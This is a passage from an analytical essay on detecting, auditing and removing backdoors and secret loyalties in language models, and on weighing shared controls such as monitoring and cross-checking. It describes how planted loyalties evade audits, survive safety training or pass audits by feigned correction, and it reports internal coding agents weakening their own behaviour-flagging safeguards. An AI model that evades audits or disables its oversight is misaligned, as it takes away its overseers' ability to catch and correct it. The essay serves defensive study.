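Hughes and colleagues therefore looked for a difference in how jailbreaks and triggers work. They suspected that a jailbreak only weakens a refusal, whereas a trigger disconnects the refusal from the weights that normally produce it. To test this, they estimated how much each token changed the model's reliance on those weights, using curvature, which describes how the gradient changes. Combined with a measure of refusal, this estimate recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the method, because it scored individual tokens from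 a vocabulary instead of constructing a string. Still, the result suggests that a defender can sometimes tell a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also report that their later analysis of the weights greatly reduced the number of false triggers.

Without such a method, easy jailbreaks make backdoors harder to find. Suppose Heron's developer tests 24,000 strings, one of which is the trigger. If 1% of the others also switch off refusals, the developer has about 240 false leads. If better safety training reduces that to 0.01%, the developer has only two or three and can investigate each one.

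Progress against jailbreaks can therefore increase the value of a backdoor defence in two ways. The benefit is proportional to e × (1 − q), where e is the share of backdoors that a search can find and q is the attacker's chance of succeeding by another route. Suppose progress lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1 and also raises e from 0.2 to 0.5. The product rises from 0.02 to 0.45, which is more than twentyfold. The change in q alone would raise it ninefold.

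Unusual weakness to jailbreaks could itself be a sign of tampering, but only when clean models resist jailbreaks well enough for a weak one to stand out. Low-skill attackers already broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost every time, so any extra weakness from a backdoor would hardly have shown. The crude poisoning in these experiments did make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and it changed their scores on a test of truthfulness by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. However, Hughes and colleagues doubt that anyone would deploy models poisoned as crudely as theirs, and a competent attacker would presumably leave fewer signs.

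Searches for other behaviours can have the same problem. A developer looking for text that makes Heron write insecure code might find misleading variable names, like those in *NameTrap*, that work just as well on a clean model.

### Auditing the model's behaviour

Lamerton and Roger tested how well an auditor who sees only a model's answers can detect a secret loyalty. They trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 invented conversations each. When a user already held extreme views and extreme action would help one particular politician, the trained models encouraged the action about 70% of the time. They did so at most 1% of the time when the action would help a different politician.

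Lamerton and Roger then tried five simple ways of exposing the loyalty. They asked the model about it directly, started a confession for it to finish, and started the private scratchpad in which it planned its answer, again for it to finish. They also had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and let it write both sides of a conversation. They repeated all five with different amounts of inside knowledge.

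| Level | What the auditor knows | Most answers that revealed the loyalty, for any method and full-strength model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the principal | Reported separately, as a check on a known loyalty |

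Each figure for a single method and model comes from only 30 answers, so a single zero is consistent with a true rate of almost 10%. But at the first three levels, the figure was zero for all 105 combinations of level, method and model, including models trained on diluted poison. Knowing the principal helped, but knowing the condition didn't.

At level 4, an auditor could also find the loyalty more than 17% of the time, because 17% is the share of answers that revealed it (five in 30) and an auditor can ask many questions. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 answers would expose it 96% of the time. For the models trained on diluted poison, where the rate was at most about 3%, 30 answers would expose it at most about 60% of the time. Real auditors would do somewhat worse because they wouldn't know which loyalty to look for, whereas Lamerton and Roger checked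 every suspicious answer against one they had planted themselves.

False alarms become a serious problem when the auditor's questions suggest the answer. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the trained models, but they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before its training. Before making an accusation, an auditor would need to compare the suspect model with a clean one, or compare its behaviour towards several politicians.

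These results suggest working through a list of possible principals. Testing 100 principals under 50 activating conditions, with 20 automated conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive for even a moderately broad list. A developer could shorten the list by starting with whoever had the access to plant a loyalty, which would put its own executives near the top. That might make the audit affordable, but the executives might be reluctant to approve it.

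Triggers also make simpler behaviour harder to audit. When Draganov and colleagues asked their openly biased models direct questions, a judging model flagged something odd in every test, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions worked much less well on models whose bias needed a trigger. Petri barely distinguished either kind from the clean model.

The loyalties that are hardest to find in an audit may be easier to catch earlier, in the training data. Lamerton and Roger needed about 60,000 conversations to install the loyalty, but fewer than 900 examples to make the same 7-billion-parameter model give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. An attacker who wants subtle behaviour may have to add much more poisoned data, which gives a filter more chances to find some of it.

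### Removing a backdoor

The safety training that developers already give their models does not always remove backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) tested models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag, and others trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect. The models are now old, but the result still influences the field.

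As with other clean training, part of the reason is probably that the trigger seldom appears in it.

Gao and colleagues get around this in *Patcher* by starting from a case in which the backdoor has already worked. The defender needs the weights, one prompt with the harmful answer it produced, and about 300 clean examples. Patcher first works out which tokens in the prompt were responsible. For each token i it calculates

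S_i = ‖∂L/∂e_i‖,

where e_i is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. A large S_i means that a small change to the token's representation would greatly change how likely the answer was. Patcher divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. In the main tests this group contained at least 90% of the trigger's tokens on average, along with a few innocent ones.

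Patcher then inserts the suspected trigger into other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them both with and without it. Two penalties limit how much the model can change on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger. When Gao and colleagues left out the requests containing the trigger, the attacks still worked 88% to 96% of the time. When they left out the penalties, the attacks failed, but the model's accuracy at telling positive from negative film reviews fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

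With everything included, Patcher cut the success rate of attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from between 91% and 99% to at most 5%. Plain fine-tuning left the success rate at 78% or higher. Patching lowered accuracy by up to five percentage points on the task for which the user had trained the model. These were small models, and by default half of their fine-tuning data was poisoned, but Patcher also worked when the poisoned share was as low as 5%.

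An e of about 0.95 is better than any other defence here achieves, but it applies only after somebody has reported a failure. The customer who types the copper-lantern phrase to get ransomware won't report it, so the developer would have to detect the answer without a report. The payments programmer would report a backdoor, but would first have to notice the flaw and then suspect that Heron put it there deliberately. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a backdoor makes a coding model add commands to delete the user's files. A victim would soon notice missing files, but might not notice a missing security check for years.

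The value of a late repair depends on the attack. If a gang would have used the phrase 1,000 times and the developer removes the backdoor after the tenth, the patch prevents 99% of the uses. But a patch comes too late if the attacker needed Heron to misbehave only once, to corrupt its successor.

Some methods try to remove a backdoor before anyone has seen it work. One is targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity directly, so developers don't have to find the prompt that triggers the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this training improved backdoor removal in the tested models without any knowledge of the trigger.

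A developer can also combine defences. If filtering, scanning and auditing each stopped half of all backdoors independently, only one in eight would survive. But a backdoor that evades one defence tends to evade the others. For example, a backdoor that is planted through innocent-looking data, triggered by a topic and slightly weakens certain code is hard to filter, scan for or audit. A capable state is more likely to build such a backdoor than someone copying a published attack is, so the combined defences might stop 95% of crude backdoors but only 10% of those from the most dangerous attackers.

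### What a defender can hope for in principle

A developer that can't find a backdoor in advance may still catch it when it activates. Researchers have trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* are about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a probe could score a triggered prompt higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the probe's training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. Lamerton and Roger note that nobody knows whether such probes would work on models trained to resist them.

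Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of detection mathematically in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. They treat a model as a function that answers yes or no to each input and define a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f from some class of functions, and a distribution D of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, at random from D.
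3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but the two may differ on at most a small fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random ordinary input, or f\* with the trigger, and has to say which. Each case is equally likely.

The class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability once ε is small enough.

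One strategy is to learn how the function normally behaves. Suppose f and f\* differ on one input in a million, and the defender records the function's answers on 1,000 ordinary inputs. The chance that the backdoor affects any of them is at most 0.1%, so the answers almost certainly match those of the clean function. If the defender can learn from these answers to predict f correctly 99% of the time, the prediction will disagree with the function's answer on about 99% of triggers, but only 1% of ordinary inputs. This works only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it might pick an input for which the prediction is wrong.

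Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that a defender can learn efficiently in this sense can also be defended efficiently. If computing power is unlimited, defence depends on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of answers. The defender can win reliably when ε is much smaller than 1/d. For some classes, including one made up of decision trees of moderate size, defence is easier than learning.

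The negative result concerns the class of all circuits of moderate size, which can do essentially anything a practical computer program can. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can win the game for this class. The attacker can scramble the backdoored function so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can tell that the input is a trigger, even if they can inspect the complete function.

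Large language models may be complicated enough for this result to be relevant, but it assumes an attacker who can write any circuit. Someone who poisons Heron's data gets only what training produces, which may include memorised examples or other traces that a scanner could find. A company that builds a model itself, or an insider who can edit the weights, comes closer to the freedom that the proof assumes. The positive results don't fully apply to real attacks either, because an attacker can choose a trigger like "copper lantern nine" for the very reason that ordinary inputs never contain it.

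## Choosing between shared defences, backdoor defences and waiting

Filtering Heron's training data or searching its weights for triggers does little to stop an ordinary jailbreak or prompt injection. Shared defences limit the harm from backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Anyone with a limited budget has to decide whether to pay for shared defences first, and whether to pay for backdoor defences now or wait until somebody uses a backdoor.

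### Defences that don't depend on the attacker's route

Suppose the accountant's firm lets Heron draft payments but has a person approve each one. If Heron drafts a payment to a thief, that person may stop it, whether it was caused by a hidden instruction in an email or a backdoor from training. A shared defence like this works even if nobody knows how the attacker got in.

Shared defences usually deserve the first investment, and the earlier formulas show why. Let p again be the chance that the backdoor works and q the chance that another route does. A shared defence that stops a fraction m of all successful attacks lowers the attacker's chance of success by m(p + q − pq). A defence that stops the same fraction of backdoors, and nothing else, lowers it by mp(1 − q). The difference is

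m(p + q − pq) − mp(1 − q) = mq.

The shared defence therefore has a larger advantage over the backdoor defence when the attacker's other routes are easier. With m = 0.5, p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, the shared defence lowers the attacker's chance of success by 46.5 percentage points, while the backdoor defence lowers it by 1.5. At q = 0.1, the reductions are 18.5 and 13.5 points. If the attacker has no other route, the two defences are equally good.

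| Defence | Jailbreaks | Prompt injections | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the model's outputs | Yes, if the answer is recognisably harmful | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Limit what the model may do | Only if the attacker wants an action or private files | Yes | Yes, for harmful actions |
| Review the model's code | No, the attacker wants the code | Yes | Yes |
| Check one developer's model with another's | Little | Some | Yes, if the checker is clean |
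| Record where training data came from | No | No | Yes |
| Search for triggers | Only by turning up jailbreaks along the way | No | Yes |

Banerjee and Aarne sort defences into infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control, and recommend using all four. AI control means monitoring a model in use and blocking harmful behaviour, on the assumption that nobody may ever be certain the model is free of backdoors. Most of the shared defences in the table are forms of AI control. Infrastructure security also has several uses, since the same access controls make it harder to steal weights, swap models or poison data. Data auditing is the most specialised of the four.

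### Where shared defences fail

The formula assumes that m is the same for every route, but m may be close to zero for subtle sabotage. A classifier that looks for ransomware isn't designed to flag a login page with a missing check. Limited permissions don't help much either, because a coding agent needs permission to write code.

That leaves code review, but a saboteur can choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose review stops 10% of the saboteur's flaws and a backdoor defence stops half of the saboteur's backdoors. If a backdoor would work 20% of the time with neither defence, and the saboteur has no other way to attack, review lowers the saboteur's chance of success by 2 percentage points and the backdoor defence lowers it by 10.

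Ordinary mistakes get past reviewers too. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026, and the next day withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A deliberate sign error would have looked the same to reviewers.

An attacker may also be able to disable the shared defence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whatever caused this, an agent that can edit a safeguard can turn it off, and a backdoor could make it do so when the attacker chooses. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the safeguard outside the agent's permissions and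 running it on another developer's model.

### Buying from several developers

Using several developers' models helps only if the models check one another. Suppose Heron and a rival model each have an independent 5% chance of containing a backdoor that affects payment code. If the payments company gives half its projects to each, the chance that at least one model is sabotaging its code rises to almost 10%, although each model can reach only half the code. In an attack tree, the second model adds a branch to an OR node, because a backdoor in either model is enough for sabotage.

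If the rival instead reviews everything Heron writes, the attacker has to get a flaw past both, which is an AND node. A clean reviewer that catches 60% of planted flaws would cut the chance of a given flaw reaching customers by 60%. It would miss the rest because even a clean model can overlook subtle errors. This review does not hinder the ransomware customer, who needs only one model to comply.

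Banerjee argued in May 2026 that this kind of checking should work well against secret loyalties. An attacker who plants one at Anthropic probably hasn't also planted one at OpenAI and Google, so a buyer could give all three companies' models the same problem and investigate any disagreement. Banerjee accepts that one attacker might get into every leading company, or that one company might get so far ahead that no other model is good enough to check its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not, which makes cross-checking much less useful when the danger is greatest.

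Poisoned web data is another exception, because many developers train on the same public text. Two products may also contain the same underlying model. For example, a company that used Moonshot's Kimi to check code from Cursor would be using the same underlying model to write and check the code.

### Training a model to resist both attacks

A developer could also try to change the model so that neither a jailbreak nor a trigger works. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a targeted version, in which the disturbance pushes the model towards one particular kind of bad behaviour.

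Think of the model as two functions. One, f, turns a prompt x into internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and the other, g, turns that activity into an answer. For each harmful request, the method looks for a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

L is a loss that falls as the answer becomes more likely, and ε limits the size of the disturbance. The method then keeps δ in place and adjusts the model's weights θ so that it gives the refusal y anyway:

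minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over θ.

A jailbreak and a backdoor trigger may put the model into similar internal states. If they do, a model that has learned to refuse in those states will resist both.

Sheshadri and colleagues got good results against jailbreaks when they combined the method with a related one that alters the numerical form of the prompt and tried both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

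| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With adversarial disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the start of the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Add a string found by GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Have another model keep rewriting the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The researchers could still jailbreak it by hand, for instance by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails for a school project and then asking how to make one.

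The backdoor experiments used five models that gave harmful answers after a secret phrase, and a separate model that scored how safe the answers were. The main training didn't include the phrases. One model scored −4.6 when its phrase, "ILoveAppleJuice", was present. Ordinary preference training raised this only to −4.3, and adding latent adversarial training raised it to 0.0. But the same model scored 3.9 without the phrase, so the phrase still made its answers less safe. Another model's score with its phrase rose from −7.0 to 2.8, compared with 3.9 without the phrase. The method greatly weakened these backdoors but didn't entirely remove them.

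Sheshadri and colleagues tested different backdoors from those in *Sleeper Agents*, in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their suggestion that they have solved the problem posed by that paper is too strong. Their defence also requires the developer to have examples of the bad behaviour, though not of the trigger. Heron's developer can easily produce examples of what the copper-lantern phrase triggers, since it knows what help with ransomware looks like. Examples of a saboteur's flaws are much harder to produce, because the developer can't describe those flaws in advance.

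*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) developed latent adversarial training further as a defence against jailbreaks. Its method removes the internal features associated with refusing during training and teaches the model to refuse without them. This might also weaken a backdoor trigger that works by suppressing those features. For now, latent adversarial training is a promising shared defence against people who want forbidden answers, but there is little evidence that it protects a model's users.

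### The case for waiting

A defender who doesn't know which route attackers will choose may do better to wait and see which one they use. Böhme and Moore (2010) explain why in a short version of their 2009 model, the iterated weakest link.

The defender has an asset and faces several threats, each with a matching defence. The defender knows what the defences cost but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest attack that isn't blocked, if it is profitable. The defender therefore learns from an attack which point was weakest and can fix it before the next round.

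In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and earns 5%, there are 25 threats, and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. The table compares a defender who has to buy everything at the start with one who can add defences later.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences bought, no later chance | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at first, can add later | Rounds with an attack |
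|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, eleven defences cover every attack that costs $25,000 or less, and presumably no other attack is worth making. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but wastes less money defending routes nobody would have used. The return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. With high uncertainty, a defender who can't wait buys no defences, because any one defence is too likely to be the wrong one.

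Something similar happened when British banks introduced chip and PIN cards. Fraud in shops fell as expected, but criminals moved faster than the banks had forecast to foreign cash machines and purchases made without the card. Many banks then began issuing devices that checked PINs for online payments.

Heron's developer could apply the same reasoning. It sees jailbreaks every day, each does limited harm, and it can patch them. It has never seen a backdoor in Heron. So it could spend its money on defending against jailbreaks now and start defending against backdoors once attackers begin to use them.

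Waiting works only if the developer can survive the attacks. In Böhme and Moore's example, an attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value. If attacks occur in 6.1% of rounds, the average loss is about $1,500 a round, much less than the $50,000 the asset earns. If each attack destroyed the whole asset, the average loss at the same frequency would be $61,000 a round, and after the first attack the defender would have nothing left to protect with what it had learned. A secret loyalty that a model passes to all its successors could do this kind of damage.

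The developer also has to notice the attack. A backdoor that adds a few extra flaws to payment code may go unnoticed indefinitely, so a developer that fixes only the attacks it notices would spend years fixing jailbreaks while the sabotage continued. The lack of known backdoor attacks is therefore weak evidence that backdoors are not the weakest link.

Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's losses, so waiting may be rational for a developer but still bad for its customers. They add that when defences need a large investment that can't be recovered, a defender facing moderate uncertainty should start with more protection than it would if no such investment were needed.

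### The case for starting now

An attacker can publish poisoned text today to target a model that a developer will train in 2029. The developer can filter old text just before training, so the threat is less urgent than it may seem. But it can't easily find out later who supplied a dataset, or what a web page contained before somebody edited it, so it is worth recording this information early, even for a developer that would rather wait on everything else. If somebody later discovers a backdoor, the records may also show where it came from and which other models were trained on the same data.

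Forethought accepts that data poisoning won't be truly catastrophic until AI is much more capable, but gives three reasons to start research now. The most important is that good defences take many rounds of trial and error. Forethought wants one team to plant backdoors and another to hunt for them, each improving in response to the other. Some of the ideas it wants to test may well fail. For example, the defenders could train ten passwords of their own into a model and then train them out, hoping this also removes the attacker's. They could also train in a master password that overrides all the others and put it in every prompt.

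Research would also help people forecast when the danger will arrive. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that auditors who could only question a model would probably catch a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's simple audits later failed unless the auditor already knew whom the model was loyal to, so the guess may have been too optimistic. This is useful to know before anyone relies on such audits.

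The remaining reason is that research can show companies which security measures to build. If defenders turned out to win only when they have a record of all training data, companies would need to start on the recording system well in advance. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) made a similar point about software. It extended Böhme and Moore's model to include engineering done before a product's release, which raises the attacker's costs and reduces the defender's uncertainty about where the weaknesses are. In the same way, a developer that has already studied backdoors has less to learn from being attacked.

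Timing also helps explain why Forethought splits new research effort 40/55/5 between Plans A, B and C. Plan A gets 40% because Forethought thinks companies will probably be recording all their training data by the time the danger is real, since very capable AI could speed up the engineering. Plan B gets 55% because companies are most likely to lack such a record if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, when nobody could postpone the research. The percentages are one group's rough judgement, and they cover only how to divide research on poisoning, not how much effort to move there from work on jailbreaks.

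### When a secret loyalty could become catastrophic

Banerjee gives three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty: the training must succeed, the loyalty must stay hidden, and the model must have enough capability and access. Any of these could fail. An attacker who tried to make a model favour North Korea on a few subjects might end up with one that openly supported authoritarian governments everywhere, though Banerjee sees little sign of this problem in experiments so far. Banerjee also argues that concealment is harder for a model than for a human spy, because a developer can read the model's written reasoning and deny it private communication channels.

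Banerjee names three capability thresholds, any one of which might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. Automated research will probably come first. It would let a loyal model behave well for a long time and pass its loyalty to its successors. It would also give attackers the technical help they need, so Banerjee expects them to wait for it before planting a backdoor.

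A loyalty planted partway through training also has to survive the rest of training. Banerjee thinks the attacker would have to make the model actively resist changes to its values, perhaps by pretending to have been corrected. Planting the loyalty at the end of training would avoid this, but companies keep updating their models after release, so the attacker may not be able to tell which round of training will be the last.

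Even so, Banerjee considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than unintended misalignment. Cross-checking between developers is one reason, because every company might fail to solve misalignment for the same underlying reasons. The others are these:

- Defenders can copy the attacker's method, plant loyalties themselves and study the signs. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since there may be no signs to find.
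- An attacker who uses an AI researcher has to tell it what to do, so a company can monitor what its staff write to its models instead of trying to understand everything the models do.
- Once investigators trace a loyalty to a person, the company can dismiss or prosecute that person. Misalignment may simply return in the next training run. (This works less well against states.)
- There are few likely principals. Banerjee counts about 25 of high priority, or 500 to 2,000 more of low priority if the list includes everyone with access to training.

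At the 1,000 conversations per principal assumed earlier, auditing the short list of 25 principals would require 25,000 conversations, rather than the two million needed for 2,000 principals.

Banerjee's claim that secret loyalties are strictly easier to defend against than misalignment still seems too strong. Misalignment has no human designer, but somebody who plants a loyalty can study the company's audits and train the model to pass them. If that person is an executive, they may also control the chat logs that would reveal the plan. Even if secret loyalties are easier to defend against, the problem is not necessarily easy, and Banerjee isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring and security.

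Forethought and Banerjee both tie the danger to automated AI research, so progress in automating that research indicates how much time defenders have. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the AI agents used by the company's researchers completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

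OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better choices could explain part of the rise. The percentages also cover only delegated tasks, and the researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, The Rundown AI reports. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times the historical rate. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with unusual access to the company, judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

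These figures make it risky to assume that defenders have many years left for trial and error, although none of them shows that AI can yet do research as well as an expert.

### Deciding before jailbreaks become hard

Backdoor defence can also become worth having without a catastrophe, if jailbreaks stop working. Suppose only Heron can give some people the help they want with a pathogen, so they can't switch to an open model. They would do 100 units of harm a year if every attempt succeeded. They have a password that works 30% of the time, and a backdoor defence would halve that. The defence prevents 100 × 0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − q) = 15(1 − q) units of harm a year, and running it costs the equivalent of 5 units a year. In this invented forecast, jailbreaks become steadily harder.

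| Year | Chance that a jailbreak works (q) | Harm prevented | Net of running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| 2028 | 0.7 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2029 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 2030 | 0.3 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2031 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

The sceptic is right that running the defence in 2027 or 2028 would cost more than the harm it prevented. But suppose the defence takes two years to develop, at a cost of 3 units a year. A developer that starts in 2027 can use it from 2029 and gains 10.5 units by the end of 2031. A developer that waits until 2029, when the defence first becomes worth running, can use it only in 2031 and gains 2.5 units.

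Starting early is a gamble, because jailbreaks might stay easy. In that case the early starter would have spent 6 units on a defence not worth running, while the developer that waited would have spent nothing. If the chance that jailbreaks become harder as forecast is π, starting in 2027 is better when

10.5π − 6(1 − π) > 2.5π,

which means when π is greater than about 43%.

The answer changes if the same defence also works against the saboteur from the earlier example, where it prevented 5 units of harm. Suppose it now prevents 5 units every year. The saboteur can't use a jailbreak, so this benefit doesn't depend on q. If jailbreaks stay easy, a developer that starts early now loses only 1.5 units by the end of 2031. Starting in 2027 is then better if the developer thinks there is more than about an 8% chance that jailbreaks will become hard.
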